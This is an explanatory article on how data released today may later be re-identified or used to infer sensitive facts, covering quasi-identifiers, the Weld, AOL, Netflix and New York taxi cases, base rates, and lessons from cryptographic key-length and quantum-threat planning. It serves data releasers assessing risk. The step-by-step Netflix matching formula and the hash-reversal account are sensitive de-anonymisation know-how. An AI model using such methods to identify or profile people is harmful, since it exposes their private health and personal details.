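# Forecasting what future AI will infer from data released today

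## Why harmless-looking data can become revealing later

Hospitals, statistical offices, companies and researchers publish records about people, usually after removing the names. How much a record reveals depends partly on its contents and partly on what its readers know and can work out, which keeps changing after publication. Forecasting what future AI will infer from data released today means estimating, before publication, what people with later tools could learn from it.

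Take an invented record from a file that a town's leisure centre releases for research on exercise:

> Member 4471 is a woman born on 9 March 1958 who lives in postcode district 12. She swims on Tuesdays and Thursdays at 7 a.m. She made no visits from 2 May to 20 July and has since used only the warm shallow pool.

The record doesn't include a name or mention an illness. But someone with a list of residents' names and birth dates could look for a woman born on that day in that district and, finding only one, attach her name to member 4471. Linking an unnamed record to the person it describes is called re-identification. Someone else might notice that an eleven-week gap followed by gentle exercise in warm water fits a hip or knee replacement. Working out a fact about a person that the data does not state is called attribute inference. Someone who does both learns that a named woman has probably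 had an operation.

Attribute inference can reveal a fact about someone without identifying their record. *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (Narayanan, Huey and Felten, 2015) gives the example of an analyst who narrows a patient called Alice down to ten records in a medical database. If all ten show liver cancer, the analyst knows Alice has it, and if only nine do, the analyst can still make a very good guess.

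### What picks a person out

No single detail about the swimmer identifies her. But sex and date of birth together allow about 58,000 combinations (2 sexes × 365 days × 80 years), so if district 12 has 10,000 residents, there are about six combinations per resident, and most residents have one that nobody else in the district shares. Details that can identify someone in combination, but not individually, are called quasi-identifiers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated in 2000 that sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later calculated 63.3%, using the 2000 census. Golle's figure drops to 4.2% when the date of birth is reduced to month and year, and to 0.2% with only the year.

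Those low percentages apply to an analyst with no other information. Narayanan and colleagues object to treating them as the risk of a release, because any other informative column can also be used for matching. The swimmer's file lists the days and hour she swims and the dates she was absent, all of which the woman in the next lane knows. Identifying someone does not take many such details. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) look back on their re-identification of Netflix film ratings. They point out that 33 bits of information, the equivalent of halving the candidates 33 times, are enough to single out one person among everyone alive.

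The list of residents and the lane neighbour's memory are both auxiliary data, a term for anything an analyst knows or can obtain besides the released data, including what a model learned in training. Whether a detail works as a quasi-identifier depends on the auxiliary data, so a releaser cannot reliably list the quasi-identifiers in advance. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) warn in *Anonymization*, a review of the field, that protections built on such a list often fail when an attacker knows just one more attribute than the releaser assumed.

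The leisure centre's file is pseudonymous, meaning that a code replaces each name but still links that person's entries. Without that link, nobody could see the eleven-week gap. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets a higher standard for anonymous data, which must not relate to an identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymous records don't meet that standard. Older documents use "anonymised" more loosely. *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) applies the term to any record that has lost its direct identifiers, so a file labelled anonymised may be no safer than the leisure centre's.

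Language models can expose the swimmer through recall or inference. In recall, a model that saw her record in training repeats it later. In inference, an analyst gives the record to a model that has never seen it and asks what happened to her in May. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, describe the model as a data store in the first case and an inference engine in the second. They regard recall of text that appeared only a few times in a model's initial training as a minor risk, but take it more seriously in later fine-tuning on small datasets. Inference requires only a copy of the record and a capable model, so keeping the record out of training sets does not prevent it. Researchers have studied recall much more than inference. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, Mireshghallah and Li classed 48.4% as work on leakage of training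 data and 5.8% as work on attribute inference.

### What changes after the release

A released file stays the same, but at least four things around it can change, at different speeds. It helps forecasters to consider them separately.

Data can become more revealing after its release because more auxiliary data appears. In 2014 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, published its payments to named physicians. Narayanan and colleagues show how such data, if it had covered the right years, could have helped to match doctors, and through them patients, in hospital claims released earlier for a contest called the Heritage Health Prize. Older records can also become auxiliary data. Altman, Wood and colleagues (2018) note in *Practical approaches to big data privacy over time* that property and criminal records made decades ago are now going online.

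Methods for matching records improve over time. The simplest ones need identical values in two files, so a mistyped birth date could accidentally protect someone from being identified. Gadotti and colleagues describe methods that tolerate such errors, and others that recognise a person's habits across files from different years.

Harmless-looking data can become revealing as the cost of piecing it together falls. Mireshghallah and Li put the cost of having an AI search tool assemble scattered public facts about a person at under a dollar per task. At one task each, the leisure centre's 10,000 members would cost less than $10,000, while an investigator who spent half a day on each would need more than twenty years. The AI may reason no better than the investigator, but it makes a search that was once worth doing only on someone like a politician or an ex-spouse worth doing on every member.

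The last change is the discovery that a kind of data carries a signal nobody had noticed. For example, Altman and colleagues note that researchers have detected indicators of Parkinson's disease in voice recordings and measured heart rate with smartphone cameras. This change is the hardest of the four to forecast. A linguist who published recordings of dialect speech before the Parkinson's finding had no reason to consider removing signs of a neurological disease.

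Data can also become less risky to the people it describes as it ages. They move house, their hair turns grey, and a bad school report matters less after thirty years. Altman and colleagues judge that the age of data slightly lowers the chance of identifying someone and moderately lowers the person's vulnerability to harm, but moderately raises the threat from new uses. These judgements come from a literature review, and "slightly" and "moderately" are not based on measurements. They also date from 2018, before a language model could infer from a swimming log that the swimmer might have had an operation.

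### Why nobody can take a release back

Customers install software security patches to protect themselves. Narayanan and colleagues observe that people who hold a dataset have no such motive to replace it with a repaired version, because the repaired version is no more useful to them than the one they have.

Withdrawing a dataset reduces its use but doesn't end it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports on MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face photographs that Microsoft had taken offline. After the withdrawal, an early count found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using it, and a search in December 2022 found four. These counts include only public projects, and nobody can count the copies on private disks. New peer-reviewed papers also use withdrawn datasets, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), partly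 because the datasets' creators often don't explain the withdrawal or tell people to stop using the data.

Restricting access reduces the number of copies, but those copies can still spread. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, vets the researchers who apply to use it. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue, 2026) describes reports from April 2026 that sellers had listed de-identified data on its participants on commercial platforms overseas. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the data covered 500,000 people and was offered for sale on an Alibaba shopping platform.

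An analyst who has a copy of the data can study it later without needing a password from the releaser or making a request that would be logged. Cryptographers already plan for adversaries who store encrypted messages until they can break the encryption ("harvest now, decrypt later"). The releaser may never learn that an analyst has re-identified someone. Narayanan and colleagues expect most re-identifications to go unreported, since journals want new techniques and people with bad intentions keep quiet.

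### Disclosure and the baseline guess

A data release discloses something if it lets someone determine a value more accurately than they could without it. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed this standard definition in 1977, and *RAPID* (Templ, Thees and Müller, 2026) quotes it. A correct guess about someone is therefore not enough to show disclosure, because an analyst might have made the same guess from population frequencies or facts already known. To measure what the release adds, one must subtract the accuracy possible without the released record from the accuracy reached with it.

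*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) describes a program that predicts the sex of construction workers in a dataset of professions and is right 98% of the time by always answering "male". A baseline that uses the known occupation also scores 98%, so by that comparison the release has disclosed nothing. The release looks dangerous if the program is compared with a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time.

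Some published studies have mistaken what can be inferred about anyone for what a model leaks about the people in its training data. In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin leaked patients' genetic markers. Their attack was 22% more accurate than guessing from population frequencies, but Francis and Wagner point out that it was only 3% more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients whose records the model had never seen. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested several attacks on trained models and found that always guessing the most common value beat three of them in three of four settings. For race in census data, that guess was right 78% of the time, while two of the three attacks were right 6% of the time.

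An average over everybody can also hide harm. Suppose an analyst guesses the names of 25 of the leisure centre's 10,000 members and gets 20 right. Precision, the share of the named matches that are right, is 80%. Recall, the share of all the people in the data whom the analyst correctly names, is only 0.2%. The attack looks like a failure when averaged over the whole membership, even though it identified 20 people. Francis and Wagner cite a study of online course records in which the attacker made three confident re-identifications among 135 targets.

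There is a real dispute about what "without the release" should leave out. Suppose the swimming file as a whole teaches analysts that a long gap followed by the warm pool usually means a new joint. They can apply that lesson to swimmers in other towns who never appear in the file. On Dalenius's wording the release has disclosed something about those swimmers as well, and Templ and colleagues accept this, while conceding that only the destruction of every meaningful relationship between sensitive and other variables would prevent it entirely. Francis and Wagner draw the line more tightly. They compute the baseline from the original data minus one person, so that general lessons count as legitimate statistics and only the gain from that person's own record counts as a loss of privacy. (Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any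 published output, restrains this narrower gain only.)

The tighter line has a practical advantage when deciding about a single release. Someone else's study may well establish the link between warm pools and joint replacements whatever the leisure centre does, but the centre's file would let a stranger apply that link to member 4471. The baseline must also use the same date as the forecast. If analysts in 2045 can learn of the operation from a dozen other sources, an old swimming log adds little.

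### The question to forecast

A checkable forecast must specify which facts an analyst could infer and about whom, who the analyst is, what auxiliary data they hold, how far the result would beat the baseline guess, what it would cost, and by what date. For the swimming file, one such question is whether, by 2045, an insurer with its own customer records and an ordinary commercial model could identify members who had a joint replaced, with 80% precision against a baseline of 1%, for under a dollar a member. The swimmer's sister could already infer this about member 4471. The question would matter much less with a date of 2090, when the swimmer would be 132.

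Narayanan and colleagues call the probability of a future privacy violation "essentially unknowable" for data protected by ad hoc removal of details. The Heritage Health Prize supports their view. The team that prepared the claims data estimated the probability of re-identifying an individual at 0.0084, assuming, among other things, that an attacker would not know the order of a patient's claims. Narayanan analyzed the same data but assumed the attacker knew the year of each visit, and found up to 12.5% of the members vulnerable. This difference is a strong reason to distrust any single probability, but a releaser can still estimate an upper limit on what a record could reveal, measure what current models extract from it, and say how the risk would change if a particular kind of auxiliary data became available.

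Someone deciding whether to release data would first look at earlier releases that failed. They would then set the protection period (how long disclosure of a fact would still harm someone) and estimate the most that any analyst could learn from the data. Next, they would test the data with current models and use the results to project what later models could infer. They would assess the legal issues and choose a form of release last, because both steps depend on the earlier findings.

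## Learning from releases that failed

Someone who cannot calculate a risk directly can look up how often similar things went wrong before. Forecasters call the similar things a reference class and the frequency a base rate. For a data release, the obvious reference class is earlier files that their owners thought safe. Most discussion focuses on four that failed. For each, a forecaster would want to know whether the file was unsafe from the start or became unsafe after publication because of new auxiliary data, better matching, easier searching or a signal that no one had noticed before.

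### Four well-known failures

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission released records of every hospital visit by state employees. As Anderson recounts in the magazine Ars Technica, it had removed names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and the governor, William Weld, assured the public that this protected patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, Weld's home city, for $20. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) explains that the list gave each voter's name, birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that the last three also appear in medical data. According to the usual account, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. In 1997 Sweeney matched the list to the hospital records and found his diagnoses and prescriptions.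 The commission had misjudged what auxiliary data already existed, so the records were vulnerable as soon as they were released.

The internet company AOL made a cruder mistake by replacing account names with numbers but leaving search queries as people had typed them. On or about 31 July 2006, it published 21 million of these queries from 657,426 accounts, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006). User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision and several people called Arnold. Schneier (2006), in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, noted that by 9 August New York Times reporters had traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. Geist (2006), in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters*, complained that the data was still online for anyone to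 read.

Netflix, then a DVD rental service, had better grounds for confidence. On 2 October 2006 it released 100 million dated film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. Its website said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves in the data reliably, because the file was a small sample and Netflix had altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov downloaded the page with this claim fifteen days after the release and set out to test it. *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset* describes the result, and a conference published their work in 2008.

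### How the Netflix attack works

The attack depended on the file being sparse. Each subscriber had rated only a tiny fraction of the films, so two people's lists seldom overlapped much. For most subscribers, no other subscriber in the file had a list even half similar to theirs.

The attacker begins with a few films that the target has seen, along with rough ratings and dates. A program compares these with every record in the file and gives each record a score, adding up the following for each film the attacker knows about:

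> 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film) × (closeness of rating + closeness of date)

The first term gives more weight to rare films. A film that 100 subscribers rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 rated. Each closeness term equals 1 when the attacker's information matches the record exactly and shrinks exponentially as the two diverge. With the researchers' settings, an error of one star lowers the rating term to about 0.51, and an error of two weeks lowers the date term to about 0.63. A wrong detail lowers a record's score without ruling it out, so the attacker can work from someone's vague memory of a conversation.

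Some record always scores highest, even if the target isn't in the file. The program therefore subtracts the second-highest score from the highest and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is 1.5 or less, it reports no match. This rule addresses Netflix's argument about sampling. When the researchers deleted the target's record and searched again, the program correctly reported no match in most cases.

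An attacker who knew eight of a person's film ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, the attacker could single out 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six of eight films outside the 500 most popular could single out 84%.

Those percentages come from simulations, in which the researchers took details from a record and checked that the program could find it again. To link records to actual people, they used the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film website IMDb, and matched two. They kept the sample small because of the site's terms of service. The best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best for one user and 15 for the other, while for nearly everyone else the gap was no more than 2. These are very strong matches,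 but the researchers could not confirm them. One of the two users had rated political and religious films on Netflix in ways that his public ratings did not reveal.

Of the possible changes after release, better matching fits this case best, though even here the novelty was modest. Narayanan and Shmatikov trace the idea of matching on quasi-identifiers back at least 60 years. Earlier researchers had applied it to demographic details because databases held little else. (AI agents have since rerun the Netflix attack.)

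### The taxi records and the table of intervals

The New York taxi records failed twice. On 18 March 2014, according to Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip*, the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission gave the data analyst Chris Whong details of 173 million trips from the previous year, which he had requested under a freedom of information law. *FOILing NYC's Taxi Trip Data* (Whong, 2014) records that he put them online on 16 June. The commission had disguised taxi and driver numbers with a hash, a function that always turns the same input into the same code and is very hard to run backwards. But only about 22 million such numbers were possible, so the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan was able to compute the code for every one in under two minutes. He then decoded the whole file within an hour on about ten computers, and published his account on 21 June.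 Public lists linked the decoded driver numbers to names.

In September a graduate student, Anthony Tockar, found trips by two film stars using dated photographs of them getting into or out of taxis with visible taxi numbers. Tockar and Gawker also remarked on how many celebrities had left no tip, until Whong pointed out that the database seems to show zero for many passengers who tip in cash. They had probably found the right trips but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A forecast of what people will infer from data should allow for false conclusions drawn from correctly identified records, because these can also harm the people named.

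Pandurangan suggested that random codes would have been safer than hashes. In *No silver bullet*, Narayanan and Felten (2014) doubt that better codes would have been enough, since the file would still contain the time and place of every trip. The commission told Gotham Gazette that it would improve its process (*TLC's Unintended Taxicab Confession*). It then restricted new requests and left researchers with less useful data, according to Data & Society's *Chris Whong on The Privacy Implications of Publicly-Available Taxi Trip Data*.

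| Release | Available from | First public failure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts insurance records (Weld's stay) | after May 1996 | 1997 | under 2 years |
| AOL searches | 31 July 2006 | 9 August 2006 | 9 days |
| Netflix ratings | 2 October 2006 | by 2008 | under 2 years |
| New York taxis, drivers | 16 June 2014 (online) | 21 June 2014 | 5 days |
| New York taxis, passengers | 16 June 2014 (online) | 23 September 2014 | 14 weeks |
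| Australian health claims | August 2016 | September 2016 | under 2 months |
| US chest X-rays | 2017 | 2021 | about 4 years |

These intervals mostly measure how long it took for a capable person to become curious and publish, not how long the necessary technology took to develop. AOL's queries included a town and a surname on the first day, and the taxi hash was weak before Whong collected his hard drive. The chest X-rays are closer to what a forecaster of future AI worries about, because software identified the patient from something in the images.

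The table also leaves out failures that have not happened yet. If a method invented in 2040 breaks a file released in 2014, the interval will be 26 years, and no list drawn up in 2026 can include it. An average of the intervals would therefore understate how long failure takes, and could not show how many files never fail. The cases do give a releaser a reason to check for weaknesses that exist today before worrying about methods that might exist in 2045.

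### Did the voter list really identify Weld?

The epidemiologist Barth-Jones disputes the best-known case in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), arguing that the voter list could not have identified Weld by itself. Cambridge had about 99,000 residents and the list covered only 54,805, so an unregistered man might have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 had Weld's birthday is (364/365)^173, or 62%, and with 150 men it is 66%.

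Barth-Jones thinks Weld was identified from news reports. Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and local television repeatedly showed footage of it. Newspapers named the hospital and reported his tests, his discharge the next day and the diagnosis of influenza, all of which would appear in an insurance record.

The 62% chance that no other man shared Weld's birthday is probably too low. The calculation includes every 50-year-old man in the ZIP code, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. If the same share applies to these men, about 61 remain, and the chance rises to about 85%. Even a man who shared Weld's birthday could have been confused with him only if he was also in the insurance file.

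Narayanan and Felten answer the objection about the incomplete list differently, in a reply to a 2014 report by Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro that had repeated it. They say Sweeney needed Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code, and could have found them elsewhere even if he had never registered to vote. If two people had matched, the medical details in the record could have helped to tell them apart. Sweeney stopped once she had made her point, but a real attacker would continue.

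This reply is convincing for an attacker who has a particular person in mind. News reports are auxiliary data, just as a voter list is, and Sweeney said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that the matching details need not be demographic. Barth-Jones's argument is stronger for strangers who want to identify anyone they can, since few people's medical emergencies are reported in the news. He estimates that the voter list put at most 29% of Cambridge's population at plausible risk, and only if they were also in the hospital data.

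### How often properly protected data fails

Defenders of de-identification (removing or blurring identifying details) say that the famous files were badly prepared. To test this, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, searched for every published attack up to October 2010 that had actually re-identified people, and found fourteen. On average, the attackers re-identified 26% of records overall and 34% in health data. The studies were so few and varied that the 95% confidence intervals ran from 5% to 48% overall and from 0% to 74% for health data.

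The 26% is the share of records re-identified within files that somebody attacked successfully, not the share of releases that fail. It also combines attacks with very different aims. The Times reporters looked for only one AOL user among 657,000. An expert witness in a court case over a cancer registry identified 18 patients out of 20.

Only two of the fourteen attacks were on data prepared to an accepted standard. In one, researchers compared British census records with a household survey and confirmed eight matches. In the other, the US health department had a team attack about 15,000 hospital records that met Safe Harbor, a standard in the US health privacy rules known as HIPAA. The team used a commercial database that an intruder could buy, and correctly identified two patients, or 0.013%. Safe Harbor removes 18 kinds of detail, including every part of a date except the year and, in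 most areas, all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that under this standard Weld would have shared his description with 7,299 other people.

El Emam and colleagues concluded that the other twelve attacks showed only that improperly de-identified data is vulnerable. All four consult on de-identification, which gives them a professional interest in the question, and *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics. That doesn't make their count wrong. The larger weakness is that the reassuring figure for health data comes from one team's work with one purchased database, some fifteen years ago. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) still cites the figure in a discussion of doctors' notes. Since the review, *Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018)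 has reported re-identifications in hospital data from Maine and Vermont.

Cavoukian and Castro got an even smaller number for Netflix, 0.0004%, by dividing the two matched users by all 480,189 subscribers in the file. Narayanan and Felten call this silly, because the researchers who matched those two had never tried to identify the rest. They compare it to dismissing a flaw in a car's lock because only one car in a million has been broken into so far.

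A fairer denominator gives a much higher match rate. El Emam and colleagues put the number of IMDb users tested at 50. Netflix had published the records of about one subscriber in eight, so even if all 50 had been subscribers, only about six would have been in the file. Two matches out of six is a third. The numbers are tiny and nobody confirmed the matches, so neither a third nor 0.0004% can serve as a base rate, but the difference between them shows how much the match rate depends on who is counted.

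El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, answered that nobody had claimed de-identification was a silver bullet. The remaining disagreement is about which attackers to plan for. Cavoukian and Castro had in mind strangers using free public data on a large scale, while Narayanan and Felten also count spouses, neighbours, political opponents and data brokers.

### Two biases and what survives them

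Published attacks are a poor sample of all attacks. Researchers choose files they expect to be able to break, editors prefer attacks that work, and files that withstand attack go unreported. These biases make releases look more fragile than they are.

Unreported attacks have the opposite effect. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who compared loan applications with a cancer registry to find out which of his borrowers had cancer. Narayanan and Felten say the taxi attack would make a good undergraduate exercise but was "nowhere near publishable".

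El Emam and colleagues calculated how many missing studies it would take to shift their average of 26%. Twenty-three unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would lower it significantly, and 65 with a 30% success rate would raise it significantly. They considered missing studies in such numbers plausible. Nobody has measured either bias, so there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

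There is no usable base rate for how often releases eventually fail, and the published cases can't provide one. Finding it would require a list of releases, including the dull ones, and a team to attack a random sample of them at intervals over many years.

The failed releases still support a rough division by type of data. Measurements of uniqueness help because they cover every record in a file, whether or not anyone attacked it. The Netflix simulations are one example. Narayanan and Felten cite another, a 2013 study of people's movements in which four random points in time and space singled out 95% of people and two singled out more than half. An attacker would still have to learn those points. But a long dated history of someone's searches, film ratings or journeys is already distinctive when it is released, and the releaser should assume that an acquaintance could pick it out.

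Tables with a few broad categories are much safer from the same kind of matching. Barth-Jones reports Sweeney's estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code could identify 0.04% of Americans in Safe Harbor data. Both that figure and the health department's 0.013% are minimums for an attacker with more auxiliary data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov would put the burden of proof on the data holder, who would have to show that nobody can link the records to people. This rule determines who loses when evidence is missing, which matters more because there is no base rate. It suits irreversible decisions, but applying it strictly would stop almost every release of detailed records, because no holder can list all the auxiliary data that will ever exist. Barth-Jones warns of the harm to medicine, which relies on de-identified records, and says that very few people, if any, have demonstrably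 suffered from a verified re-identification. Holders could still reasonably be required to show which type of data a file resembles and what happened when someone competent attacked it.

Like the failed releases, the leisure centre's swimming file contains identifying detail. It gives every member's full birth date, as the Massachusetts records did, and a dated history, as the Netflix data did. The centre could publish only the year of birth and the number of visits in each year, which would bring the file much closer to Safe Harbor. But a researcher could then no longer see how long member 4471 stayed away or when she came back, so the file would be less useful for research on exercise, which was the reason for releasing it.

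## Setting how long the data must stay safe

If the leisure centre publishes only birth years and yearly visit counts, the reduced detail has to protect the swimmers for as long as exposure could harm them, perhaps for decades, against analysts using tools that don't exist yet. Cryptographers have planned for such adversaries since the 1970s. They specify the adversary's resources, decide how long a message must stay secret, and choose a key that should withstand the adversary's progress over that time, with a margin for error.

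### Choosing a key for a future adversary

A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. An adversary who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another, and each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number of possible keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) starts with a list of attackers and their budgets, from a hacker with $400 to an intelligence agency with $300 million. The US government's cipher at the time, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys. Blaze and colleagues estimated that the hacker would need 38 years to find one and the agency 12 seconds.

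*Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for the next 20 years. The 15 extra bits allow for an attacker whose computing power doubles 15 times in 20 years, or once every 16 months. The recommendations apparently came from a one-day meeting, but the margin was still sufficient 20 years later. By early 2016, the world's bitcoin-mining machines were making about 10^18 guesses per second at a roughly comparable task. At that rate, trying every 75-bit key would have taken about ten hours, and trying every 90-bit key would have taken 39 years.

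Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, considered it virtually impossible to measure an unknown attacker's power, so they started from a past case instead. DES came into use in 1977 with a review due every five years, and they assumed that it had been strong enough for commerce until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. An adequate key for year Y therefore has

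> 56 + (Y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits

This gives 72 bits for 2002 and 105 for 2045, rounding up. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, by Giry and Bulens, turned the method into an online calculator. The user enters the year until which a system needs protection and gets the key size.

US agencies follow *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker, 2020), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that matches a cipher's strength to the number of years the data must stay secret. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) summarises the guide's timetable, under which 80 bits of strength is no longer adequate and the minimum rises to 128 by 2030. A record encrypted in 2026 that must stay secret until 2036 should therefore have 128 bits from the start. In a draft revision, NIST (2025) moved the approval dates, which need updating more often than the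 method, into a separate document.

A data releaser can copy the first two steps directly by listing possible analysts with their budgets and fixing a date. Lenstra and Verheul's shortcut is harder to copy because it needs a past case that everyone accepts as adequate, and people have not agreed on any detailed dataset that was safe for a known number of years.

### How two old forecasts turned out

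In August 1977 Martin Gardner described a new cipher, RSA, in his *Scientific American* column. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to make it. Gardner printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and reported an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of the cipher's inventors, that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994 a team that included Arjen Lenstra announced the factors, after about 600 volunteers had run the calculation on some 1,600 computers for eight months.

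Faster computers explain only a small part of this error. The estimate assumed a slow method of factoring, and the inventors' technical paper of February 1978 gave a formula for the running time of a much faster one. For a 129-digit number, that formula gives about 23,000 years on a machine performing a million steps per second. The 1994 team used roughly 5,000 years of such a machine's time, so the 1978 formula was quite close. But few readers in 1978 would have expected hundreds of strangers to lend their computers to the project by email.

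Even an accurate estimate of how long one person would need using today's method can therefore give a false sense of safety. One example is the estimate that an investigator would need twenty years to study the leisure centre's 10,000 members.

Critics of DES made better forecasts than its defenders. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try all 72 quadrillion keys in about a day, but the government continued to approve the cipher. By April 1994 Bruce Schneier was listing DES with the comment "key too small", according to figures shared with a mailing list in *Table of Key Lengths and Brute Force Cracking Times* (May, 1994). In 1996 Blaze and colleagues estimated that a company department with $300,000 could build special chips and find a key in three hours. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a search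 machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

The critics somewhat overestimated the attackers, but anyone who believed them in 1977 would have lost very little by using a longer key. The organisations that trusted DES until 1998 took a larger risk because, under Lenstra and Verheul's assumption, the cipher had already been inadequate for 16 years. The first key-search machine may also have been built before 1998, since an intelligence agency would have had no reason to announce one.

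### Harvest now, decrypt later

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA by factoring numbers quickly, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. It could also break the elliptic-curve ciphers that protect much of the internet's traffic. Nobody has built such a machine, but an adversary can intercept and store encrypted messages today and decrypt them if someone does. The Quantum Space's *PQC Migration* (2026) notes that this threat, called "harvest now, decrypt later", matters most for information that must stay confidential for many years.

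A longer RSA key would not solve the problem. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030. The margins in key-length formulas allow for growth in the same kind of computing power, but they do little against a new method of attack.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has left the change too late. It is in trouble if

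> x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. The organisation will send its last message under the old encryption y years from now, and that message must stay secret for another x years. If z is less than x + y, an adversary who stored the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

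Estimates of z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, vary widely. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) linked to a related article that contrasted forecasts of five to seven years with the cryptographer Adam Back's 20 to 40. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that such a machine could arrive within five years. NIST estimates that y, the time needed to adopt the new ciphers across all deployed technology, could be 10 to 20 years.

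A hospital that must keep its records secret for 25 years and needs four years to change its encryption has a total of 29 years. Its records are safe only if the machine takes at least that long to arrive. If z is 7, an adversary could read some of them for 22 years while they were still sensitive, and if z is 20, for nine years. Changing the encryption tomorrow would cut the total to 25 years, which is still longer than most of these forecasts of z.

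Governments have set deadlines even though forecasters still disagree. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out NIST's final plan. NIST will deprecate the vulnerable ciphers after 2030, meaning organisations use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035, EconoTimes reports. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to change how they exchange keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign documents by the end of 2031. New US national-security systems must support the new ciphers from 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). Coker lists 2029 as the target for Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft.

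Preparation is behind schedule. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 large agencies had fully addressed the three preparatory practices it examined.

### Adapting the inequality to published data

For a data release, x is how long the data must stay safe, and z is the date when a particular analyst could afford to make a particular inference. Adversaries have to intercept and store encrypted messages, but a publisher of open data gives them copies.

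Data published once cannot be migrated, because the releaser cannot replace the copies afterwards. So y is zero, and the data will not stay safe long enough if x > z.

Suppose the leisure centre's manager judges that news of a joint replacement could harm a member for 10 years, perhaps by affecting a job or an insurance premium. She also thinks that an insurer will be able to infer the operation from the reduced file 12 years from now. On these figures she can publish, because the inference would become possible two years after the news could no longer harm the member.

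Now suppose that the centre publishes a new file every January and has promised a university not to change the format for three years. In a continuing series, y is the time needed to stop or change it, so x + y is 13, which is more than z, at 12. Today's file is still safe, but the members in the file published in three years will need protection until year 13, and the insurer can make the inference from year 12. The last safe publication date is z − x, or two years from now. To stop or change the series by then, the centre needed to give its three years' notice a year ago.

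The releaser has more control over y than most users of encryption do. If the agreement with the university had allowed the centre to stop at a month's notice, the series would have passed the test for almost two more years. A short notice period is easy to arrange at the start of a series, but it doesn't protect files already published.

A series can also bring z closer if the centre keeps the same code for each member, because every new file is then auxiliary data for the earlier ones. Six years of visit counts for member 4471 would show a sudden drop and recovery that a single year's count could not.

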